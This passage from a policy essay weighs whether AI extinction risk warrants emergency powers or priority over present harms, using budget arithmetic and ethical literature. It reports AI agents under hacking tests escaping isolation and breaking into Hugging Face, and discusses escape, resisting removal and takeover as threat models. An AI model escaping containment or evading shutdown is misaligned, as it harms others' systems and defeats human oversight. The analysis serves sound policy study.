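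The gravity of an emergency can still affect how much power a government gets. The legal philosopher Tanguay-Renaud (2009) explains in *Making Sense of 'Public' Emergencies* that Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 sorts emergencies into grades. A natural catastrophe, pandemic or industrial accident allows the government a fairly short list of measures, which it must tailor closely to the event. A war allows it to make almost any order it reasonably believes necessary or advisable. An AI system's escape from a laboratory would be hard to place on this scale, because its cause would resemble that of an industrial accident but its possible consequences would be worse than those of most wars. An official who considered only the consequences would invoke the widest powers.

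### Imminence

The political philosopher Michael Walzer uses the term *supreme emergency*, which he took from Winston Churchill, for the rare situation in which a danger justifies what morality ordinarily forbids. The danger must be horrifying and imminent, so an extreme danger that is far off does not qualify. His main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities, deliberately killing civilians, when a Nazi victory seemed close. Walzer defends the decision hesitantly. He thinks the rule against killing civilians still applied, and that the leaders bore guilt for overriding it.

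Sanders does not need to meet such a strict standard, because pausing the training of an AI model does not kill anyone. A government would need a stronger justification to imprison researchers without trial.

Hinton's "maybe a year" was one of several warnings in 2026 that the danger was close. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wrote that it "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will matter greatly. He expects coming models to automate AI research and improve themselves, and warned that people could lose control of the result. According to Common Dreams, he was reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's model Claude. Nobody had yet verified the proof.

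The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not offer to slow down at Meta. Wang may fear that rivals would carry on without him, but a warning is more convincing when the person giving it gives something up. Anthropic's announced halt to its most advanced work is better evidence that its leaders are really alarmed, though they could be wrong.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

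To kill everyone, an AI system would have to act outside its limits, continue after people tried to stop it, and have some means of destroying the whole species. The break-in is good evidence that the first can happen. It is weak evidence for the second, because OpenAI could act against the agents once it knew about them, and no evidence for the third. Yann LeCun's view that such incidents mostly reflect engineering failures is a reasonable description of this one, but it is less reassuring as a prediction, because a developer that needs a week to recognise its own agents may not have that long when the agents are much more capable.

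Expert forecasts are a bigger problem for the case for imminence. Sanders told the Senate that most scientists believe AI could become smarter than humans "in the very near future". But in June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert on its panel expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it comes this century. The survey used a demanding definition, requiring an AI to be better than nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Sanders's claim and the survey can both be true, since an expert whose best guess is 2050 may still think 2028 is possible. The institute also suspects that its experts are underestimating the pace of progress. Even so, informed people disagree by more than twenty years, and a government could not honestly tell a court that the timing was settled.

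Hinton's one year is a deadline for Congress to act, so it doesn't conflict with his estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction over the next few decades. Spread evenly over thirty years, that chance would be only about 0.35–0.75% a year, which seems too low to require action within months. But nobody expects the risk to be even. It would be low until someone built a system capable of causing extinction, and much higher after that.

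Tanguay-Renaud defines an emergency as a situation that poses a risk of significant harm and requires urgent action to avert or reduce that harm. The harm may be some way off, as long as the action is urgent. If a ship will hit a reef in an hour and takes an hour to turn, the captain has an emergency now. So a person can accept the 2050 forecast and still think AI is urgent, provided they can explain why action has to start this year.

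### The need for extraordinary means

A grave and urgent danger justifies extraordinary means only if ordinary ones are not enough. The usual reason they are not enough is that they are too slow, and Hinton's deadline is short.

A year is long enough to pass a law, however. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. But those lawmakers had just seen the attacks. American governments have usually waited for a disaster before regulating new technology, too. Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Campaigners against superintelligence want lawmakers to act before a disaster as fast as they do after one.

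Emergency powers get round this difficulty only if the president is already convinced. Hindustan Times, citing the Guardian, reports that the Trump administration had not acted on the calls for restrictions. In August, Trump said that communities that rejected data centres risked becoming "backwards and poor". The politicians who most wanted to stop advanced AI in December 2026 therefore could not rely on emergency powers, because only the president could declare an emergency and he did not want to stop it.

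Losing a vote is also different from running out of time. If Congress debates a pause and rejects it, the decision may be a terrible mistake, but a faster procedure would only have led to it sooner. A president's emergency order would not bind companies in other countries either, any more than a statute would. TechRadar points out that without enforceable international agreements, those companies could keep building what American law forbids.

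The kind of danger also affects which means are suitable. In *Securitisation and riskification*, the international relations scholar Olaf Corry (2012) distinguishes a *threat*, which directly causes harm, from a *risk*, which is a condition that makes harm possible. For example, police can arrest an arsonist (a threat) at once, but dealing with a town's dry timber buildings (a risk) takes building codes and years of inspections. Corry argues that politics about risk tends towards this kind of long-term precaution and should not be confused with securitisation. He uses the distinction to question scholars' claims that climate change has been securitised.

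An AI agent that was copying itself across the world's computers and resisting removal would be a threat, whereas cheap chips, published methods and competition between companies are a risk, because these conditions might produce such an agent. Sanders's speech was mostly about these conditions, although he used the language of a threat.

Corry later applied the distinction to existential risk with Tom Hobson of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) accept that treating risks as security matters may help people prepare for distant dangers, but warn that it could also spread exceptional measures much further than anyone intended. A government can stop measures against a threat when the threat is gone, but the conditions that make harm possible are almost everywhere and never entirely disappear. To remove every condition for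 building a dangerous AI, a government would have to watch universities, hobbyists and anyone who owned enough computers.

The warning about pervasive surveillance describes a tendency, and how seriously to take it depends on what the government has to watch. If dangerous models need huge data centres full of specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on a few hundred buildings, but the worry is much more serious if a laptop is enough. As the amount of computing needed falls, a modest inspection system could become intrusive even if nobody changed its purpose.

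### An emergency without an end

People generally expect an emergency to end, and even Walzer's supreme emergency did. Once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting Germany, Britain no longer depended on bombing cities to survive. Its air force then bombed them more heavily, and Walzer condemns these later raids. He can do so because he can say roughly when the bombing stopped being excusable.

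It is much harder to say when an AI emergency would be over. A pause on training can end when a regulator has written safety rules, but a ban on superintelligence has to last as long as anyone might be able to build it. That may be forever, and enforcement could get harder as computers improve. Cato's reply to Sanders ends with the novelist Robert Heinlein's remark that nothing is as permanent as a temporary emergency, which applies most strongly to a ban of this kind.

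A danger that people must manage indefinitely, such as a large dam or a nuclear reactor, is better described as a *standing hazard* than as an emergency. Countries that have dams and reactors employ permanent inspectors, require licences and publish rules. They can acknowledge that a dam is dangerous and still reserve emergency powers for when it cracks.

One account of how AI might destroy civilisation fits this description particularly well. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic upheaval gradually weaken institutions and people's trust in them. Each disruption is survivable on its own, but eventually a modest shock that a healthier society would have withstood sets off a chain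 of failures that ends in irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh offers this as a hypothesis, without assigning it a probability. If she is right, there may never be a good time to declare an emergency. Most of the damage will already be years old when the final shock comes, and preventing it would have taken years of ordinary maintenance.

Defenders of emergency framing can reasonably reply that the comparison with a dam assumes somebody will see the crack, and a superintelligent system might give very little warning. Suppose it takes three years to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate a treaty, but a dangerous system becomes recognisable only six months before it does irreversible harm. A government that waits for the warning will start two and a half years too late, because it needed to act while everything still looked normal.

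Walzer accepts similar reasoning about war, although not in his discussion of supreme emergency. Elsewhere in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a state may strike first, even before an attack is imminent, if it faces a "sufficient threat". He means that the enemy evidently intends to injure the state, is actively preparing to do so, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits.

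The last of these conditions, the danger of waiting, fits the case for acting early on AI, but the first, an intent to injure, does not fit well. AI companies do not intend to injure humanity, and people disagree about whether a future AI system would. Walzer requires all three conditions. If the danger of waiting were enough by itself, a state could justify attacking any neighbour that was growing stronger.

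Walzer thus requires imminent danger before a government may bomb civilians, but less than that before it may attack an army. This suggests a sensible rule for AI, that the more severe the measure, the closer and clearer the danger must be. Fairly uncertain forecasts could justify requiring tests before a powerful model is released. A government would need much better evidence to shut a laboratory without a hearing, and something close to Walzer's full standard to detain its staff.

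Another weakness of the argument about a closing window is that people can make it every year. The laboratories did not stop when the 2023 pause letter asked them to, and by late 2026 Hinton and Bengio were warning that a year or less remained. The earlier warning may have been right, and a chance to act therefore lost. But anyone can say this after any missed deadline, so the argument cannot justify emergency powers that last until the danger has passed.

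Calling AI extinction risk an emergency can support building permanent controls quickly. The emergency would be short, at the start of a long hazard, and would have a recognisable end, when the regulator had its staff and rules. Advocates can accept nearly everything critics say about endless emergencies unless they want exceptional powers for as long as superintelligence remains possible.

### Evidence that should change minds

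The clearest evidence for an emergency would be an AI system that its developer knew about, tried to shut down and could not. This did not happen in the Hugging Face break-in, and in Corry's terms it would turn a risk into a threat. Hinton and Bengio are already alarmed, so it would be more informative if experts who expect general AI around 2050 changed their minds, especially if they could point to results that independent evaluators had reproduced. It would also be more informative if several of Anthropic's competitors also halted, at a real loss to themselves and without a court or a customer forcing them to.

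The case for calling AI extinction risk an emergency would weaken if models kept improving while escapes became rarer, and if outside evaluators confirmed that the containment works. This would support LeCun's view that the failures of 2026 were faults engineers could fix. A long stall in AI capabilities would also weaken the case, because it would give legislatures the time that advocates say they lack.

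Hinton's year will be up by the end of 2027. If Congress has done nothing by then and humanity is still here, that will not show he was wrong, because he gave a deadline for acting, not a date for the disaster. But if he then gives Congress another year, people will have good reason to discount the deadline. Anyone who sets such a deadline could make it easier to judge by writing down now what they expect AI systems to be doing when it passes.

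## Whether ranking survival first means suspending other claims

A government can rank preventing extinction first and still consider other claims. Critics of existential-first priority often write as if ranking survival first already meant refusing to hear those claims, and so do some supporters. Depending on how strict the ranking is, lower-ranked claims may get less money, have to wait, or never be considered.

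### Lexical order, weights and a guaranteed minimum

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) describes the strictest kind of ranking, a *lexical* order, in which people must fully satisfy one principle before they may turn to the next. "Lexical" is short for "lexicographical", because a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only when the first letters are the same. Under this order, no amount of progress on a later principle makes up for a shortfall on an earlier one.

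The usual alternative is weighting, in which people decide how much each principle counts and trade one off against another. Rawls thought this unsatisfactory because people choose different weights, and if they can't give reasons for them, "the means of rational discussion have come to an end". A lexical order avoids this problem, but Rawls admitted that it seems to offend our sense of moderation and that in general it "cannot be strictly correct". He defended it only as a useful approximation in special conditions.

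One of Rawls's conditions for ranking principles makes it harder to justify putting existential risk first. A principle can come first only if its demands are limited and people can meet them, since otherwise the later principles never apply. Rawls put equal liberty first because he supposed that a society could secure it. He said the principle of utility could not come first because it would make the others redundant.

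"Reduce extinction risk as far as possible" is like the principle of utility in this respect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people can never eliminate existential risk, because a physical catastrophe that began long ago in a remote galaxy might reach us at any moment. People can do more about AI risk, but some of it will remain for as long as they have computers and know how to use them.

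An advocate could instead set a target, such as getting the risk from AI below one in a million a year, and turn to other aims after that. This would formally satisfy Rawls's condition, but somebody would have to certify that the risk had fallen that far, and leading experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

Under a *guaranteed minimum*, the government first sets aside enough money for a definite purpose, such as hiring enough officials to answer every complaint about an automated decision within three months, and spends the rest on extinction risk. This fits Rawls's condition better than existential-first priority does, because the government can meet the minimum in full and then spend on something else.

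### A budget of ten blocks

Suppose a government divides its AI budget into ten equal blocks. The first block it spends on extinction risk lowers that risk by 1 percentage point, and each later block lowers it by half as much as the one before. Each block it spends on present harms saves 1,000 people from wrongly losing their benefits, or from something about as bad. The numbers are made up, but falling returns are realistic, since a sensible government funds the most promising safety work first.

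| Rule | Blocks for extinction risk | Risk reduction (points) | People spared present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority | 10 | 1.998 | 0 |
| Weighting, one point = 10,000 people spared | 4 | 1.875 | 6,000 |
| Weighting, one point = 80 million lives | 10 | 1.998 | 0 |
| Guaranteed minimum of three blocks for present harms | 7 | 1.984 | 3,000 |

Under lexical priority, the tenth block lowers the risk by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 51,200, and 1,000 people lose their benefits as a result. The decision would be the same if a million people were to lose them.

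A treasurer who uses weights must decide how many people spared equal one percentage point of extinction risk. If she says 10,000, the fourth block is worth 1,250 people and the fifth only 625, so she stops funding extinction risk reduction after four blocks. If she instead counts a point as 80 million lives, the expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction, even the tenth block is worth about 156,000 lives, so she spends everything on reducing extinction risk.

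Her budget is now identical to the lexical one, and the two would differ only if circumstances changed. With a bigger budget, she would switch to present harms after the seventeenth block, whereas under lexical priority she would never switch. She would also switch if one block could spare 200,000 people. Until then, a supporter of existential-first priority offers the benefit claimants little reassurance by saying she is "only weighing" the two aims.

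She doesn't need much confidence in the safety researchers either. At any weight above 512,000 people per point, she gives all ten blocks to safety research, so she could believe that the researchers exaggerate their results a hundredfold and still fund nothing else.

In the table, the guaranteed minimum spares 3,000 people but gives up about 0.014 points, which are worth about 1.1 million lives at 80 million lives a point. At that weight, the minimum can't be justified by the arithmetic. Its defenders have to argue either that the government owes those 3,000 people something, or that the last few blocks don't have the effect given in the example.

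The second argument has considerable merit. Nobody can measure the effect of a safety programme to a hundredth of a percentage point, so in a real budget the treasurer would be comparing people she could name with a number she had more or less guessed. The ninth block might achieve nothing, or even add to the risk by helping companies build more powerful models sooner.

### Ignoring the small gains

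One compromise is to keep lexical priority but ignore trivial gains, say those below 0.01 points, but then the right allocation depends on whether spending decisions are made separately or together. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) shows this problem with thresholds of this kind. In the example, blocks eight, nine and ten each lower the risk by less than 0.01 points, so if the treasurer decides on them separately, each should go to present harms. Together they lower it by about 0.014 points, so if the treasurer decides on them together, all three should go to extinction risk.

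Huemer thinks that anyone who believes in lexical priority has to choose between this inconsistency and two other bad options. One is to let even the slightest chance of serving the higher aim override lesser goods, which is absurdly demanding. Someone who ranked artistic masterpieces above all lesser goods would have to give every charitable donation to training artists, because almost anyone has some chance of producing one. The other is to require certainty, in which case the priority would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

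Calling extinction infinitely bad makes the problem worse, because a government that did so could not even prefer a 1% chance of extinction to a 20% chance. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that all cure a deadly disease but have different chances of killing the patient: one in five, one in a hundred and one in a hundred million. The doctor should obviously give the third. But infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so if the patient's death is infinitely bad, all three drugs are equally bad.

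Smith thinks lexical priority can survive these problems if decision-makers may disregard very small risks, and if they judge how small a risk is by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by how improbable it is. He doesn't claim that anything has lexical priority. His solution may not do much to support putting existential risk first, since human extinction has never happened and someone could easily argue that it is abnormal enough to disregard.

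### Bostrom's sum

The figure of 80 million lives counts only people alive now, whereas Bostrom counts everyone who might live later. He supposes the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives. With that many lives at stake, the treasurer would not switch to present harms until the thirty-eighth block.

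This is his most cautious estimate. If future minds run on computers, he estimates 10⁵² lives. He gives that figure only a 1% chance of being right and concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives".

*Help me understand this expected value calculation* expresses confusion about this last figure, which is wrong. Bostrom's numbers multiply to 10³⁰ lives, but he wrote 10²⁰, understating the result by a factor of ten billion. An error of that size would ruin most calculations, but here it doesn't change the advice, which suggests that the advice depends little on getting the facts right.

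Bostrom states the conclusion more carefully than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He writes that one "might" argue from these sums that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. His rule, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, but he calls it at best a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral ends. He also offers it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. That may describe a philanthropist choosing a cause, but it doesn't describe a benefits office well, because the office has to answer to particular people.

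Longtermism is the view that protecting humanity's long-run future should be a leading moral priority. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, argues that on this view a tiny improvement in the odds of survival would seem to justify "almost any means", including steps that killed millions in the near term, though it accepts that not all longtermists contemplate such steps. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the milder complaint that strong longtermists have no principled guidance about when living people should come first.

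The objection that tiny probabilities of enormous gains outweigh everything else is strong, but it is hard to avoid the problem without drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

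Someone who doesn't accept every swap, and so avoids being reckless, has to say that a tiny drop in probability can outweigh any gain, which Beckstead and Thomas call timid. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible, and they are not inclined to deny this principle either. So a critic who points out that Bostrom's reasoning is reckless has found a real problem, but must either accept timidity or reject the principle to avoid it.

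The objection matters less for AI policy than it first appears. If Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is anywhere near right, the risk is not tiny. People buy insurance even against risks as small as the tenth block's one chance in 51,200. The objection does work against arguments that rely on billionths of billionths, but an advocate can drop those arguments and still use the 80 million figure.

David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) disputes the calculation itself. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a change in humanity's chance of surviving all of the next billion years. To have even that small a chance, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so the seemingly small change would mean making each century roughly a hundred thousand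 times safer, and people alive today can do little about the risks of the distant future.

In another paper, "High risk, low reward", Thorstad argues that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower, according to Harris's *Summary*. If extinction is likely in every century, people who survive this one will probably not last much longer, so there is less future to save. In one simple model described in a post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, if the risk is 20% a century, reducing this century's risk can never be worth more than five times the value of a single century.

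However, this does little to help critics who want to prioritize present harms. If a century is worth eight billion lives, then under the same model, cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth about two billion. That is a tiny fraction of Bostrom's figure, but still thousands of times the 512,000 needed to fill all ten blocks. The dispute over the far future therefore has very little effect on the treasurer's decision. She needs to know whether the last blocks reduce the risk at all, and what she already owes to other people.

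### Duties to particular people

Suppose an algorithm wrongly stops a woman's disability benefit, and the law gives her a right to appeal to a human official. If the ministry discards her appeal, it wrongs her in particular, and she can take it to court. By contrast, a treasurer who moves money from a digital skills course to AI safety leaves the people who would have taken the course worse off, but does not necessarily break a duty to any of them. However the government ranks its spending, the woman keeps her right to appeal unless the legislature repeals it.

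Rawls holds that each person has an inviolability that "even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override". Even if this is too strong, the budget example leaves something out, because it counts a person whom the government wrongly cut off the same as a person who lost the same amount of money in a storm. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* similarly argues that no method that adds up wellbeing from a detached point of view can show who wronged whom, or what the history between them was.

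Rights cost money. If the treasurer spends all ten blocks on extinction risk, the woman keeps her right to appeal, but nobody is in the office to hear it. A spending decision can make a right unusable without repealing it, so the treasurer has to set aside money for the duty before dividing the budget. This is the best argument for a guaranteed minimum, and it does not depend on how many lives a point is worth.

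The duty to offer appeals against automated decisions is also cheaper to meet than it looks, because the ministry owes it only if it makes such decisions. If it can't afford the appeals, it can switch the algorithm off. Other duties, such as not opening people's mail without a warrant, cost hardly anything. The budget example gives no reason to drop those, because doing so would free hardly any money.

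### Postponing, overriding and denying a claim

"Setting a claim aside" can mean three quite different things, and the woman's appeal shows how far apart they are.

The ministry might *postpone* her claim. It would tell her that it has moved half its appeal officers to AI safety until the end of the year, will hear her case in January, and will pay the arrears with interest if she wins. It would still accept that it owes her a hearing.

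It might *override* her claim and compensate her. Parliament abolishes appeals for a year because it needs the officials elsewhere, and pays a fixed sum to everyone whose benefit the algorithm stopped. She doesn't get what the ministry owed her, but by paying her Parliament acknowledges that she has lost something. Compensation works reasonably well when the loss is money, but badly for a migrant whom an algorithm helped to deport to a country where he is in danger.

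Or the ministry might *deny* that she has a claim, replying that nobody can complain about benefits while the survival of the species is in doubt. She gets no date and no payment. Officials may not even keep a record of her case, which would make it hard for anyone to find her later and put things right.

Putting extinction risk first can mean giving it more money, which need not involve setting other claims aside. It can also mean acting on it earlier, which postpones some claims. Lexical priority also postpones them in theory, but the risk never reaches zero, so the postponement never ends. A ministry that keeps postponing a claim without setting a date has in practice denied it. The critics' step from "survival comes first" to "other claims may be set aside" therefore holds for lexical priority.

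Whether warnings about extinction actually draw money and attention away from such claims is a question of evidence. The ranking alone doesn't settle it.

### Triage

People who defend hard priorities often compare them to triage. According to Parshley (2020), in *Who gets to live?*, triage aims for the greatest good for the greatest number. Elmore (2016), in *We are in triage every second of every day*, extends the idea far beyond hospitals, arguing that our choices always have life-and-death consequences and that it is irresponsible to pretend otherwise.

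Money spent on one thing cannot also save a life elsewhere. But doctors do triage under conditions that make it tolerable, and AI policy meets only some of those conditions.

A doctor sorting patients in a corridor can examine all of them. The people an algorithm has wronged are present in the same way, but extinction would kill everybody and has not yet harmed anyone. Hospitals do sometimes act for patients who haven't arrived. In the spring of 2020, many put off hip replacements to keep beds free for expected Covid-19 cases. This is a much better comparison for AI than the corridor, and it is a clear case of postponing, because the hip patients stayed on the waiting list.

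Doctors also work from criteria set in advance. ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis standards of care insights webinar transcript*, from a US government service that advises on health emergencies, urges hospitals to include a common approach in their plans before resources run short. It emphasizes a sound process over any particular scoring system. When Covid-19 overwhelmed hospitals in Los Angeles, officials were slow to declare "crisis standards of care", the formal step that triggers rationing protocols. A medical ethicist explains in Gonzaga University's *COVID-19 Crisis in Los Angeles* that without the declaration, rationing still happens, but at the bedside and with less transparency. AI companies publish thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous, which is a start, but these don't cover whose claims should wait, or for how long.

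Triage also allows for review. A nurse rechecks patients and moves someone up the queue if he gets worse, and the staff soon learn whether they judged correctly. Courts and legislatures can review AI policy too, as long as the government acts through ordinary law. But they can't easily learn from the results, since a year would usually pass without extinction whether the policy was good or useless.

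Finally, triage ends when the beds are free again. A danger that lasts as long as people can build superintelligence offers no such moment.

Even where the comparison with triage works, it doesn't support lexical priority, because doctors in triage do not give everything to the gravest case. They may give up on a patient who would use ten ventilators for a tiny improvement in his chances, and treat ten others instead. A patient at the bottom of the list also keeps most of his rights. The staff still owe him pain relief, and no surgeon may take his kidneys, even if someone else needs them more.

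Sætra and Danaher suggest a more ordinary comparison that fits better. A chemical company has to prevent spills today and also prepare for a future in which its carbon-heavy business may be impossible. Competent managers do both, in proportion to each risk. The treasurer still can't tell from this what a point of extinction risk is worth, so her difficulty with the 80 million remains. But the company has to obey the pollution laws however worried its managers are about its future, and its neighbours can sue if it doesn't.

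### The dead have no rights to exercise

Supporters of existential-first priority have a good answer to the argument from duties. The woman who wants her benefit back can receive it only if she and the official who hears her case are alive. On this view, survival doesn't compete with her right, because preventing extinction protects her right along with everyone else's.

Rawls's own theory gives this some support. Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* reproduces his rule that a government may restrict basic liberties "only for the sake of liberty". A restriction that narrows liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberties that everyone shares, and an unequal liberty must be acceptable to the people who get less. If the danger is real, a law that forbids companies to build superintelligence could pass the first test, because extinction would end every liberty. The second test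 is harder to pass. Benefit claimants might well accept a delay that everyone shared, but they have little reason to accept one that fell only on them while the AI companies carried on as before.

The answer is weaker than it sounds, because the choice is hardly ever between rights and survival. With the tenth block, 1,000 people are certain to lose something, while everyone's chance of survival improves by one in 51,200. People need to be alive to enjoy anything, yet they accept small risks of death when they cross roads and climb ladders. Food and clean water are also conditions of exercising rights, and governments secure them without putting every small improvement in the water supply ahead of the courts.

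The kind of world people survive into also matters. Bostrom, who later considered worldwide surveillance as a safeguard, counts some futures in which humanity survives as catastrophes comparable to extinction. A permanent suspension of rights could be one of them, so people who put survival first because all rights depend on it have their own reason to insist that suspended rights be restored.

The answer is strongest when the gain is large and the loss is temporary. If delaying every benefits appeal by six months would free enough skilled staff to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, the delay would be hard to refuse. Most of the claimants would probably agree to it, since extinction would kill them too. But this justifies a delay, or perhaps an override with compensation. It gives the ministry no reason to tell the woman that she never had a claim. If the policy works, she will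 be alive in six months, and the ministry will still owe her a hearing.

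## Whether extinction warnings draw effort away from present harms

Critics charge that extinction warnings push benefit claimants and warehouse workers out of view, even if the people who put extinction first sincerely want to protect those groups too. O'Sullivan argues that attention, money and regulation increasingly go to AI systems that nobody has built, while labour protections depend on outdated laws. He treats any time spent debating how to control an imaginary machine as time taken away from dealing with algorithms that harm millions of people now.

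In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are more cautious. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on distant and present dangers could in theory inform each other. But they argue that when advocates use calculations like Bostrom's, no present harm can compete. The budget example supports this when the weights are high enough, but it doesn't show how many officials or donors actually decide that way.

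Two other critiques concern how people talk about AI. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that dramatic language about extinction wins attention from politicians and the media, and that resources spent on one possible future inevitably come from something else. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) compare the alarm to a *moral panic*, in which the media and public figures exaggerate a threat and turn people against a scapegoat, usually a marginalised group. With AI, they say, company executives spread alarm about their own products, which advertises how powerful the products are and distracts people from the strain on power grids, water and workers.

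Swoboda and colleagues state the charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from present harms.

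For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does, and some of the money could pay for work on present harms. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about an AI takeover might think removing bias from training data is a poor use of time.

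They are right to ask for evidence of causation. However, their second premise is too broad because they treat distraction as a single effect, while the critics describe at least four. The public might worry less about present harms, donors and governments might spend less on them, legislators might pass laws that miss them, and officials might stop listening to the people who suffer them. These effects can occur separately, so a critic who is wrong about the public could still be right about officials.

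### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how extinction warnings affect the public in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

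One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every question appeared in all three studies.

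The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted P value corrects for this, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
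| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

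If the extinction headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the seven in the table's last rows did.

In Study 2, the fall in perceived impact narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. Study 3's published figures imply that any fall was probably no bigger than about 0.2 points out of ten. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement per category instead of all of them. Either difference might explain the odd result.

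The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias or job losses. But they measure the effect of one reading, not of years of coverage. They also let people rate every danger highly. If someone gives both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, her ratings don't show which she would choose to raise with her representative.

For earlier evidence about behaviour, Swoboda and colleagues draw on a 2023 review by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself nearer to the extinction-risk camp. He found that Google searches for prominent critics of AI companies, and for organisations working on present harms, mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. His statistical model linked greater interest in existential risk to somewhat fewer searches about copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which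 campaigns against biased software. Grunewald calls this weak evidence because the model probably leaves out other influences on the searches.

Luccioni and LaCroix provide better recent evidence, although it counts against their argument. They report that opposition to data centres was one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and that places as different as New York State and Thailand had temporarily halted construction. Residents were objecting to the strain on land, water and electricity in the same year that Hinton and Bengio gave some of their most urgent warnings. But the protests don't show that every present harm gets attention, because a content moderator's trauma is much easier to miss than a data centre being built nearby.

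*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that extinction warnings simply distract individuals, but leave open how institutions set agendas, award funding, choose experts and direct regulators. For example, a parliamentary committee could spend nine of its ten hearing days on superintelligence even if every voter remained as worried about discrimination as before.

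### Money

Organisations worried about extinction have a great deal of money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. That paper dates the gift to 2024, when the press reported it, but the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021.

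The critics' organisations have much less money. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in a 2021 grant, and $1.1 million over two years in an August 2023 grant. The second grant was worth more per year and came after that spring's warnings, so it is hard to argue that the warnings drew this funder away from DAIR. In November 2023, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

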